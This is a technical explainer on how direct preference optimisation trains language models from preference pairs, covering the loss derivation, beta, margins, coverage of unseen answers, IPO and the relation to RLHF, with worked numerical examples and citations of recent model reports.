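# How Direct Preference Optimisation Generalises Across Different Kinds of Preference Data

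## How direct preference optimisation works, and what it means for it to generalise

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, a chosen one that a person or another model has judged to be better and a rejected one judged to be worse. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the change measured against a frozen copy of the starting model called the reference model. Developers apply DPO to a chatbot after pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

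*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate scoring model to human comparisons, then adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), until its answers score highly. DPO pursues the same goal by training the language model directly on the comparisons with one loss function. It needs no scoring model and samples no new answers during training. GPT-4, used as the judge, chose the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

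The pairs in any training set are a small sample of what people ask and what a model might reply. DPO generalises when training on those pairs also improves how the model ranks or writes answers where the prompts, wording, domain or standards differ from those in the training set. The loss function partly explains when this happens.

### From comparisons to a loss function

The derivation starts from an assumption about how judgements arise. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

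$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. This model of preferences is a strong simplification because it puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent two groups of judges with opposite preferences.

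An explicit reward model estimates these scores directly. It is usually a language model with an extra linear layer on top, which turns the final internal representation into one number per answer. Its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. RLHF then looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

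$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term favours high-scoring answers. The second penalises the model $\pi$ for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This penalty is beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that it keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

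This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, derives line by line. Writing the penalty as an average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score. These products do not sum to 1, so the next step divides them by their total, $Z(x)$. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best model is therefore

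$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every possible answer. DPO gets round the obstacle by solving the equation for the score instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula the awkward term cancels, since both answers in a pair share a prompt and hence the same $Z(x)$. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models and nothing else. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed judgements gives the DPO loss for one pair:

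$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. A DPO-trained model can therefore also score answers it didn't generate. Because $\hat r$ leaves out the prompt-dependent term $\beta \log Z(x)$, implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

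Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. But the theorem doesn't establish which of these rewards training on a finite set of pairs will produce. An explicit reward model computes its score from a representation of the whole answer, whereas the implicit reward adds up changes in the probability of every token (a word or fragment of a word). The two can agree on all the training pairs and disagree elsewhere. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) test this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by training both on the same pairs.

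### Beta, the gradient weight and one worked update

In the derivation, beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and it plays the same role in the loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a share $p$ of judges prefers the chosen answer, perfect training would multiply the reference model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. If three in four judges prefer the chosen answer, that factor is $3^2 = 9$ at beta 0.5 and $3^{10}$, about 59,000, at beta 0.1. A lower beta therefore lets the same level of agreement move the model further from the reference model. If every judge agrees, the factor is infinite and there is no finite optimum. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which the loss treats as unanimous agreement.

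How hard one pair pushes on the model depends on the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the term in square brackets raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\cdot)$, is the gradient weight, which lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model's output degenerate.

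Partway through training with beta set to 0.1, a chosen answer might have a log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, of +2, which means the model gives it about 7.4 times its original probability. The rejected answer might have a log-ratio of −3, which leaves it with about a twentieth of its original probability. Multiplying these log-ratios by beta gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, and the difference between them, the learned margin, is 0.5. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.474, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.378. Multiplying the weight by beta gives a push of 0.038 upwards on the chosen answer's log-probability and an equal push downwards on the rejected answer's. Both pushes act through the same parameters, so the two probabilities need not move by equal amounts.

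| Learned margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts with a learned margin of zero, because the model and the reference model are identical before training. As the margin grows, the pair influences training less, but its influence never reaches zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −2 for the chosen answer and −7 for the rejected one would also give a learned margin of 0.5. The chosen answer would then be less probable than before training, an effect called likelihood displacement.

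### Three meanings of "margin"

Papers on DPO use "margin" for different quantities that need not be correlated. The quality gap is how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one, as rated by a person or a scoring model. Pair similarity is how alike the two answers are, in wording or in the model's internal representations, whatever their quality. The learned margin is the difference in implicit reward, 0.5 in the example above, which Chen and colleagues call the "reward margin". The quality gap exists before training, while the learned margin is defined only for a particular model, and training aims to increase it.

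A preference pair for the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" might have the chosen answer "17 × 24 = 408" and the rejected answer "17 × 24 = 418". The texts differ by only one digit, but the quality gap is wide because one answer is right and the other is wrong. The learned margin is zero before training and could take any value afterwards. Two accomplished poems on the same subject would show the opposite pattern, sharing hardly a phrase but differing very little in quality.

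The plain DPO loss uses the judge's choice of answer but not the size of the quality gap, so a pair that split a panel 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous one. The similarity between the two answers is not an input either, but it still affects training because answers that share most of their tokens push much the same parameters in opposite directions.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Prompts can shift while the general kind of task stays the same. For instance, Lin and colleagues train reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with several answers to each. They then use those models to score answers to a separate collection of instructions.

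The answers can shift while the prompts stay fixed. In another of their tests, the prompts still come from UltraFeedback, but versions of Llama 3 8B write the answers and GPT-4 judges them. This kind of shift is hard to avoid, since a model's own answers change as it trains.

In a wording shift, the phrasing changes but the content stays the same. For example, a user might type "tl;dr?" instead of "Please summarise the post above", or an editor might turn a paragraph into bullet points. A ranking based on substance should stay the same after such a change, but one based on surface cues may not.

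A change of domain introduces new subject matter and usually changes the prompts, answers and wording together. Rafailov and colleagues ran the first such test of DPO when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Lin and colleagues use a very similar change as their example of a prompt shift. Because the categories overlap, interpreting a result depends on knowing what the experimenters held fixed.

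The standard of judgement can change even when the prompt and answers stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a PPO model under two sets of instructions. When GPT-4 judged only which summary better covered the important information, the DPO model won 47% of the time. When it also judged which was more concise, the DPO model won 54% of the time. Human judges preferred the DPO model 58% of the time. Some developers deliberately train on more than one standard. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes using one judging prompt to score most answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10 and another to score answers to safety-related prompts from 1 to 5. Unlike the other shifts, a change of standard may change which ranking is correct, so a model that perfectly applies the standard it was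 trained on can still fail a test that uses the new one.

### Ranking accuracy, win rate and refusal rate

Ranking accuracy is the share of unseen preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The score can be the implicit reward, which Lin and colleagues use, or the answer's probability under the model, which Chen and colleagues use, and the two can rank the same pair differently. Suppose that in the worked example the reference model gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −40. After the changes described there, the values are −48 and −43. The model now ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, but it is still almost 150 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one.

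Chen and colleagues consider plain probability a more practical measure, because users receive samples from the model, not from a ratio of two models. They prove that the ranking by probability flips only once the learned margin exceeds beta times the reference model's initial error, which here means a margin of 1. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked. Most of the well-known chat models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. These percentages can't be compared with accuracies computed from implicit rewards.

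Win rate is the share of prompts for which a human or machine judge prefers the answer the model writes to a baseline answer. Refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declines to answer. A high refusal rate is desirable for requests that would cause harm but a defect for ordinary ones, so the rate can be interpreted only if the prompts are known. In presenting its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes balancing refusals for safety against compliance for helpfulness as a key technical challenge.

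A model can do well on ranking accuracy and badly on win rate, or the reverse, because win rate is measured on answers the model writes, while ranking accuracy is measured on answers that already exist. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that the model might hardly ever produce those existing answers, in which case ranking them correctly is weak evidence about the quality of its own. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared the two measures on four tasks, mainly using identity preference optimisation, a close relative of DPO. The models tested had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model judged them in place of humans. Models trained on a fixed set of pairs classified those pairs better than models trained on their own fresh answers. But among the models trained on fixed pairs, accuracy had almost no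 correlation with win rate.

In Chen and colleagues' Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still near those of the reference model. As the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still declining then, so this was not the usual kind of overfitting. The researchers suspect that pushing the learned margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. That remains a conjecture, and the models were small by current standards, but the pattern is a good reason not to read a falling loss as a sign of better answers.

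A model's refusals can be wrong even when its ranking accuracy or win rate is high. A model that refuses harmless questions might still rank the refusal above the harmful reply in every safety pair, because no pair in the test contained a harmless question. A win rate on everyday requests would reflect those needless refusals but not a failure to refuse dangerous requests.

### Where developers use DPO in 2026

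Lambert dates DPO's spread to the autumn of 2023, some months after its introduction, when developers found data and settings that worked and released models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. By 2024 it was a standard stage in open recipes, including those of Llama 3 and Tülu 3, according to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. The most capable models of 2026 mostly rely on other methods. Lambert and Timbers describe large-scale reinforcement learning and, in DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the distillation of more than ten specialist models into one. Lambert thinks DPO will produce a solid model but not the best one.

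DPO remains common among developers who publish their methods. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes DPO on more than 200,000 pairs covering conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. The developers of LLM-jp-4 used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. They sampled four answers per prompt from the model itself and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness, they kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 out of 10 and led by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, which controls only one narrow aspect of how similar the two answers are.

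Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, was trained on pairs with a wider quality gap. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, for 125,000 of these pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones.

Other developers use online DPO, which generates the pairs continually from the current model. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses it as the last training stage for both its instruction-following and reasoning models, and also changes the loss to weight each answer by a reward model's estimate of the probability that it is the better one. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar weighting. In the usual form of such a loss, a pair on which the reward model is 55% confident pulls the learned margin towards 0.2, and one at 95% pulls it towards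 2.9, so the estimated quality gap does affect training.

The Swiss project Apertus uses both forms. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that online DPO alone was enough for the model with 8 billion parameters, but that the 70-billion-parameter model gave short, brittle answers when trained this way. For the larger model, the team added a stage of DPO on fixed pairs before online DPO. To make these pairs, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters wrote the answers, a judge model scored them, and the team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

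Apertus used a beta of 25 in the fixed-pair stage and 0.1 in the online stage, while LLM-jp-4 used 0.5. The value of 25 is so much larger because that stage divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. For a 250-token answer, it is equivalent to a beta of 0.1 on the whole log-ratio. All of the Apertus preference training ran with the models' optional thinking mode switched off, but average scores with thinking switched on also rose, by 4.2 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger.

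## What the training pairs determine and what they leave open

The DPO loss includes only the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The model could give a vast number of other answers to the same prompt, and their probabilities after training depend on where training starts and how the network's parameters link one answer to another. Coverage, the extent to which the training pairs include the kinds of answer the trained model could produce, therefore matters a great deal for DPO on a fixed dataset.

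### An answer that no pair contains

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: one chosen, one rejected and one that appears in no pair. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Sensible training would move probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one and leave the third unchanged. The table compares such a model with one that has shifted probability to the third answer, using a beta of 0.1.

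| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Sensible | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.567 | 0.37 |
| Drifted | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 | 1.21 |

Because the reference model gives the two paired answers equal probability, the learned margin is beta times the log of the chosen-to-rejected odds. The sensible model has odds of 15 to 1 and a margin of 0.271. The drifted model has odds of 100 to 1 and a margin of 0.461, so its loss is lower. Yet it writes the unseen answer nine times in ten, and the chosen answer has fallen to a quarter of its original probability. A model with probabilities of 0.075 for the chosen answer, 0.005 for the rejected answer and 0.92 for the unseen answer would have the same loss as the sensible model.

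Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that for any model that minimises the loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the covered answers to a prompt by a common factor and spreading the remaining probability over the uncovered answers in any way produces another model that minimises the loss.

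Whether the drift does harm depends on how good the third answer is, and the pairs contain no information about that. This is one reason why, as *Preference learning made easy* points out, a model's DPO loss can improve while its win rate falls. Sampling the pairs from the initial model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model's answers change during training.

RLHF treats the third answer differently. Its KL penalty is an average over answers sampled from the model in training, so the penalty is more than three times as large for the drifted model as for the sensible one. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem based on this difference in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only pair compares the first two answers. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answer has zero probability,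 so a model with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises it. PPO cannot produce that model, because the RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor, which leaves the third answer's probability at zero. They conclude that the solutions PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

The word "proper" depends on that zero, however. Language models give every answer some probability, however small, so any language model is the RLHF optimum for some reward function. The drifted model in the table is what RLHF would produce if its reward model scored the unseen answer 0.29 above the chosen one. The pairs don't rule out such a score, because the reward model trains on the same comparisons. In practice, the methods differ because PPO can sample answers the pairs don't cover during training, so the reward model scores them and the KL penalty applies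 to them, while DPO on fixed pairs never evaluates them.

Xu and colleagues also tested this with small neural networks choosing among eight answers to each of eight prompts. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low. This toy experiment shows that the drift can happen in ordinary gradient training, but not how often it happens in a large language model.

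### Does an uncovered answer's probability stay fixed?

Theorem 4.1 in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict all this. According to the theorem, if a good answer never appears in the preference data, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. The paper uses this to argue that DPO cannot promote good answers that are missing from the data. If the theorem were literally true, DPO could not promote missing bad answers either, so it could not produce the drifted model.

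The proof works with the log-ratio $f(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ of each answer. It writes one step with learning rate $\alpha$ as

$$f_{t+1}(y) = f_t(y) - \alpha\, g(y)$$

where $g(y)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that answer's own log-ratio. An answer outside the pairs does not enter the loss, so its $g$ is zero and its log-ratio stays put. The hidden assumption is that every answer's log-ratio is a separate dial that training can turn without touching the others. In a real network, training changes the parameters $\theta$, and the log-ratios change as a consequence:

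$$f_{t+1}(y) \approx f_t(y) - \alpha \sum_{y'} g(y')\, \nabla_\theta f(y) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(y')$$

The sum runs over the answers in the pairs. The probability of an uncovered answer $y$ stays fixed only if the terms add up to zero, for instance because the gradient for $y$ is orthogonal to the gradient for every answer in the pairs.

Even without a neural network, training on a pair can change the probability of an answer outside it, because probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4, the rejected answer 0.4 and an unseen answer 0.2. A large step that adds 1 to the chosen answer's log-probability and subtracts 1 from the rejected answer's changes these values to 1.087, 0.147 and 0.2, which sum to 1.434. Dividing by that total gives 0.758, 0.103 and 0.139, so the unseen answer loses almost a third of its probability. If the reference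 model instead starts at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the same step and division give 0.373, 0.353 and 0.274. The unseen answer now gains, because the rejected answer was so probable that lowering it removes more probability than raising the chosen answer adds.

Taking smaller steps doesn't make the theorem hold. Whenever the paired answers start with different probabilities, the effect shrinks only in proportion to the step size, just as the intended change does. Long answers each have such small probabilities that normalising over whole answers hardly matters, but a language model also normalises at every token, so lowering the probability of one opening word raises the probabilities of its alternatives.

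Shared parameters matter more in practice. Kim and colleagues, who prove the same result about uncovered answers, tested it by taking one gradient step on a single pair and measuring the probabilities of several answers. The chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers barely changed, as their theorem predicts. But an answer close in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was in no pair. When they took a step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen answers became less likely, because updates for one answer also change the probabilities of others.

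DPO also depends on this spillover to generalise. If Theorem 4.1 held exactly, training on a finite set of pairs could never improve an answer outside that set. A narrower version of the theorem still holds. The data give no direct signal about an uncovered answer, so its probability changes as a side effect of changes to other answers, and no judge has checked the direction of that change.

Measurements on language models suggest that the side effects can be large. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers gradually declined during DPO. Since probabilities sum to 1, the lost probability must have gone to answers outside the pairs. The decline alone doesn't show whether those answers were paraphrases of the chosen one or nonsense.

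*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies answers that already had a high probability as one group likely to gain more. Its test sampled 500 answers from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. Five probable correct answers formed the preferred set and five incorrect ones the dispreferred set. The model's most probable answer was in neither set. DPO raised the probability of the preferred answers, but it also raised that of the excluded answer. The arithmetic above gives the same tendency, because rescaling multiplies the probabilities of all uncovered answers by the same factor, so the most probable of them gain most in absolute terms.

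### The optimum as a ratio of two densities

For answers that the pairs cover, we can work out exactly what minimises the loss. Pan and colleagues do this without assuming that judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model. They assume instead that, for a given prompt, the chosen answer comes from one distribution, with density $p_w$, and the rejected answer comes independently from another, with density $p_l$. Here, a density is the probability that a distribution produces a given answer.

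Consider any two answers, $a$ and $b$. They appear as a pair with $a$ chosen with probability $p_w(a)\,p_l(b)$, and with $b$ chosen with probability $p_w(b)\,p_l(a)$. The loss on this pair is lowest when the model's predicted odds that $a$ beats $b$ equal the odds in the data:

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \log \frac{p_w(a)\,p_l(b)}{p_w(b)\,p_l(a)} = \log\frac{p_w(a)}{p_l(a)} - \log\frac{p_w(b)}{p_l(b)}$$

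The right-hand side splits into one term for each answer, so a single implicit reward, $\hat r(y) = \log(p_w(y)/p_l(y))$ plus a constant, satisfies every pair at once. Replacing $\hat r$ with beta times the log-ratio and solving for the model gives Pan and colleagues' Theorem 4.3:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO's optimum is the policy that RLHF would produce with $\log(p_w/p_l)$ as its reward, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are an answer's probabilities under the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. This reward measures how much more likely the answer is under the first distribution than the second, which may differ from how good it is. If beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the reference probability cancels and DPO reproduces the distribution of chosen answers.

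A small beta magnifies this resemblance. Suppose 6 in 11 chosen answers contain a bulleted list, compared with 5 in 11 rejected answers, and the two sources are otherwise identical. The density ratio is 1.2 for answers with a list and 1/1.2 for answers without. At a beta of 1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of 1.44. At 0.1 the factor is $1.44^{10}$, about 38, so a difference of nine percentage points in the data would take a model from using lists half the time to using them about 97% of the time. The model would also use them on prompts where a list is out of place. Training normally stops well before the optimum, which weakens the effect.

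The formula also explains why the third answer in the earlier example is poorly determined. Where both densities are close to zero, their ratio can take almost any value. An answer that the chosen source would write once in a billion attempts and the rejected source once in ten billion has a density ratio of 10, which a beta of 0.1 turns into a factor of ten billion. Swapping the two frequencies would give a factor of one ten-billionth. No realistic dataset contains enough copies of such an answer to tell these cases apart, so the factor the model learns depends on how the network extrapolates.

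Pan and colleagues infer from the formula that the quality of chosen answers matters more than that of rejected ones. They argue that two sources of rejected answers that differ only where $p_w$ is small can lead to nearly the same model. This holds as long as the rejected density in that region remains well above the chosen density. If both are near zero, the ratio no longer keeps the model away from that region, and rejected answers that cover the model's likely mistakes become valuable.

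The strongest assumption in the derivation is that the chosen and rejected answers are independent. The Olmo 3 pairs should come close to satisfying it, because their chosen and rejected answers came from two different models. The assumption fails when a judge picks the better of two answers from one model, because whether an answer is chosen then depends on the other answer. In that case, the odds for each pair may not split into one term per answer, and the density ratio is only an approximate guide.

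### How often answers appear, and against what

At the density-ratio optimum, a sufficiently flexible model fits every pair at once, so it doesn't matter how often each pair occurs, provided it occurs. Real models can't always do this. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a model too restricted to match all the comparisons. The pair frequencies then act as weights on the errors. If comparisons between the first two answers far outnumber the rest, DPO learns the desired reward. Under other proportions, it can move the model the wrong way or not at all. The example assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation of the loss, so covering every answer doesn't guarantee a good result even when there are plenty of labels.

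Kim and colleagues describe how the sampling of answers shapes each step of training. In their theorem, the change in an answer's log-ratio is proportional to

$$\big[P_{\mathrm{true}}(y\text{ wins}) - P_{\mathrm{model}}(y\text{ wins})\big] \times \text{frequency of } y$$

The first probability is how often the answer beats the answers it is compared with in the data, and the second is how often the model's implicit reward predicts that it will. The same number of appearances therefore has less effect as the prediction approaches the actual win rate. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons gains probability if the model predicts 50% and loses probability if the model predicts 90%. The formula has the same weakness as Theorem 4.1 because it leaves out the influence of other answers, but it is a reasonable guide to how an answer's own comparisons change its probability.

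Whether the first step of DPO training raises or lowers an answer's probability depends on the answers it is paired with as well as its quality. Suppose a good answer has a Bradley-Terry score of 2, a mediocre one 0 and a poor one −2. The mediocre answer beats the poor one 88% of the time, so if a dataset pairs only those two, the first step raises the mediocre answer's probability. If the dataset instead paired it with the good answer, which beats it 88% of the time, the first step would lower its probability. The first dataset ranks its two answers correctly, but training on it still moves the model towards the mediocre answer because the good one is missing.

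In a simplified model of training, Kim and colleagues show that more frequent high-quality answers strengthen the gradient and make optimisation easier. Without such answers, the loss is flat in the directions that would lead to better ones. They use this result to argue for adding better answers to a fixed dataset and for regenerating the data as the model improves, which can extend coverage to new regions.

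### One label per pair and the unbounded margin

So far the optimum has been finite because the same pair of answers could appear more than once, with either answer preferred. Most datasets label each pair only once, so a wider margin always lowers the loss and there is no finite optimum.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer always beats another, the optimal model gives the loser zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is set to be. A single label has the same effect even when only 80% of people prefer one answer, and one time in five that label will favour the answer most people like less.

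In a test with three answers and one label for each of the three pairs, where the labels ranked the answers in a consistent order, DPO moved all the probability to the top answer at every setting of beta. The same mechanism pushes an answer's probability towards zero if the answer appears in only one comparison and loses.

An explicit reward model has the same problem in principle, since its ideal scores for the two responses in a one-sided pair are infinitely far apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe in RLHF because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty in the next stage can then counterbalance them. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so developers have to rely heavily on early stopping.

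Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the model maximises. RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred, which run to infinity as the probability approaches 1. IPO maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a dataset of single labels this leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

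IPO sets a target for the difference between the two log-ratios. At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, which corresponds to a learned margin of 0.5. If the difference exceeds the target, the loss rises again and the gradient pulls the margin back. Beta therefore controls distance from the reference model again. With two answers, a reference model that rates them equally likely and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at a beta of 1 and 99.3% at 0.1, whereas DPO pushes it towards 100% at both.

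IPO does not solve the coverage problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its solution is unique when the data cover every answer the reference model can produce, and they give a three-answer counterexample for when the data don't. In the example at the start of this discussion, the target for IPO at a beta of 0.1 is for the chosen answer to be about 148 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.795 for the chosen answer, 0.005 for the rejected one and 0.2 for the third roughly meet that target, but so do 0.1, 0.0007 and 0.8993. IPO's bounded margin limits how far training separates the chosen and rejected answers, but it doesn't determine where the displaced probability goes.

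### Whether DPO and reward-based training have the same optimum

DPO's appeal rests partly on the claim that it optimises the same objective as RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only under a condition: the RLHF optimum must give every chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected answer in its pair. The RLHF solution implies

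$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

so the condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the reward difference can make up. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −50 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, the reward difference is 0.5 and beta is 0.1. The right-hand side is −10 + 5 = −5, which means that the RLHF optimum is still 148 times more likely to write the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues regard this as a legitimate compromise between reward and penalty. DPO, they argue, keeps pushing the chosen answer up and so pursues a different objective.

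The theorem is less general than it looks. The proof that DPO and RLHF diverge raises the chosen answer's odds slightly above the RLHF optimum and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it includes only one label for the pair, and with one label the loss falls whenever the margin grows, whether or not the theorem's condition holds. If the reference model had favoured the chosen answer by 10, the RLHF optimum would be 15, and DPO would still push the margin beyond it.

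If the data contain both labels in the proportions that the rewards imply, about 62% to 38% in this example, the DPO loss reaches its minimum at exactly −5, as RLHF does, even though the condition fails. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove more generally that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever the reward-fitting problem has a finite minimum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign. The divergence they describe comes from one-sided labels, the problem that IPO addresses, and not from a poor reference model as such.

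Their observation about reference models still matters when training stops early. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs from UltraFeedback, with beta at 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69. Differences that large arise easily because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so longer answers tend to be less probable. To reverse a reference preference of 46, DPO needs a learned margin of 4.6, and by then the pair's gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01. The loss can therefore fall a lot on many pairs while the model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO corrected few of the reference model's misrankings.

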